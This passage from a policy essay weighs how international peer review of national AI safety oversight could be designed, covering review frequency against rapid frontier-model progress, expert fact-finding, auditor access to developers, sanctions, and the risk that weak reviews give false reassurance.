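The share of recommendations that are specific could also be different for AI. Lane notes that campaigners have urged reviewers to make their recommendations specific, measurable and time-bound. If specialists wrote the recommendations and 60 of the 100 were specific, the same acceptance rate would produce 31 specific promises instead of 19. But Norvia would probably refuse more of them, because it could no longer fulfil them by giving a speech.

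### Five years at the frontier

A government reviewed in December 2021 would have its next review around the end of 2026. It would then have to explain what it had done about recommendations written before OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

Epoch's index gives a rough measure of how much can change. The record stood at 155 at the start of 2026. New models broke it in February, March, April and June, and Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 raised it from 169 to 174 on 9 November. That is a rise of about 19 points in a little over ten months. (Epoch changed its method during the year, which moved scores by about one point on average.)

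The longer trend since September 2024 is 14 points a year. If it continued, the record would rise 70 points between five-year reviews. By comparison, Claude Fable 5.2 is 48 points above GPT-4, which was released in March 2023. Extending a linear trend from two years of data over five years is unreliable, but progress would have to slow a great deal before five-year reviews seemed frequent enough.

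Even preparing for a review takes long enough for the leading AI models to change. Members of the nuclear convention had to send their reports by September 2025 for a meeting in April 2026. Between October and March, five models set new records on Epoch AI's index. According to *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026), no model since GPT-4 had held the lead for much more than three months. If a country's report described its best model, that description would often be out of date by the meeting.

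A model's score on the index does not directly measure its ability to do real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two that lead the index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Some recommendations also stay useful for years. Advice to test for one particular skill may be useless within a year, but advice to give a regulator the power to demand test records would have been as sensible in 2021 as it is now. A long review cycle therefore does more harm to recommendations about models than to recommendations about institutions.

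### What different designs would cost

AI oversight could avoid the slow review cycle by reviewing countries every year. At the treaty bodies' usual pace, reviewing all 193 UN members would take 77 weeks, but an AI review of ten countries would take only four. Yearly meetings would also allow the repeated questioning that seemed to help in the torture study. However, few parliaments can pass a law in a year, so delegations would often have nothing new to report, and reviewers might come to expect no progress.

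Another option is to hold a review after an event such as a serious accident or the release of a much stronger model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* assumes that most progress comes in big jumps every one to two years, which would suit this design. But AI models set new records much more often than that in 2026, and reviewing each one would have kept delegations in Geneva for most of the year. A higher threshold would tempt companies to release improvements in smaller steps. A trigger based on accidents depends on governments admitting to them.

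The safety standards could be updated on a separate schedule from the peer reviews. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes reviewing and updating the standards regularly. *International Agreements on AI Safety* cites Heim and Koessler, who think computing thresholds may need revision as often as every couple of months. A committee of specialists could make these revisions, while governments met less often to review one another. But governments would then be answering for rules that had changed since their last review, and some would justifiably complain.

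Reviewers could also make fewer recommendations. In the third cycle of the Universal Periodic Review, the average state received recommendations on 68 themes, and no minister can take a personal interest in all of them. If each reviewer could make only one recommendation, it would have to choose what it cared about most. The state under review could be required to give a written reason for every refusal, as New Zealand did voluntarily in 2024. However, a strict limit would make some reviewers drop an awkward subject in favour of a safe one, and an ally might well use its only recommendation to suggest training.

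The cases better support expert fact-finding. Carraro's interviewees trusted the treaty bodies' experts to describe a country accurately, and FATF's visits uncover weak enforcement of good laws. The World Internet Conference group, whose leaders work in Beijing and Cambridge, wants countries to coordinate verification so that others can check safety commitments and follow them over time. Specialists from rival countries can evidently agree on this. Experts are scarce, though. An expert told Schwab and colleagues that Canada's national research council had only recently advertised for people to evaluate frontier models. Many of the best candidates work for the companies whose models they would evaluate, and Wagman's proposed panels would include members from the private sector.

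A small group of states would be quicker to set up than a universal review and would cover most frontier AI development. SCSP, an American policy institute, suggests peer review of national AI regulators within a body where a state's votes depend on how many leading developers it hosts. If the United States had six such companies, China four and two other countries one each, the United States would hold half of the states' votes. That might persuade it to join, but it would let the country most in need of review write much of the standard. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* lists the small number of countries taking part in joint assessments of frontier risks as a problem. A group of two would be even worse, because each member's only reviewer would be its main rival.

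Access to developers would improve the evidence most. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for auditors to have deep, secure and timely access to companies, and for several levels of assurance depending on how much they could check. Without needing to see the models, foreign officials could ask whether a company had notified its government before a release, whether it had shared its risk assessment, and whether outside testers had used the finished model or an earlier version. A national auditor could confirm the answers, but the other governments would have to trust that auditor, and each extra person with access increases the risk of a leak.

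Material consequences have the best record of changing laws, but they are also the most likely to drive states away. Under the certification plan of Trager and colleagues, a country might have to restrict trade with countries that failed certification to keep its own certificate, which would stop members from quietly trading with them. But if the United States refused certification, every member would have to choose between its certificate and American AI, and most would surely choose the AI. Material consequences also give governments a reason to hide their problems from reviewers, which is partly why the nuclear convention has no penalties.

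### Could a weak review be worse than none?

A poor review might do harm by making people feel safe. Suppose a public institute in Norvia tests every frontier model before release, but it had only three days with an early version of one model and never tested it with the tools that customers use. Reviewers congratulate Norvia on its testing. The model's developer repeats the praise in its advertising, parliament drops a bill on compulsory audits, and a bank connects the model to its payment system.

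Something like this may have happened with nuclear power before Fukushima. Japan attended the reviews, but that did not mean its supervision was good. The risk is greater in AI because the tests behind a favourable review are weak. *International Agreements on AI Safety* quotes the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe.

Even without a review, developers already reassure people by publishing their own safety frameworks and test results. A review would at least let other governments question these claims in public. It could also publish a list of the questions a government did not answer and the claims nobody had checked. Norvia's result would then include the fact that the institute had tested an early version for three days, and a journalist could investigate further.

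This is a good but incomplete reply, because governments will still quote the praise and leave out the caveats. A long, careful result also has less force than a simple grade or list. A review that graded countries on AI safety would get more attention, but it would also mislead more people.

As a compromise, reviewers could name only the governments that fail, as FATF does, and never declare that one has passed. They could publicly list governments that refuse to test models or answer questions, and tell the rest only what remains unchecked. Some people would still take a country's absence from the list as a sign that it had passed, a risk that already exists with FATF's grey list.
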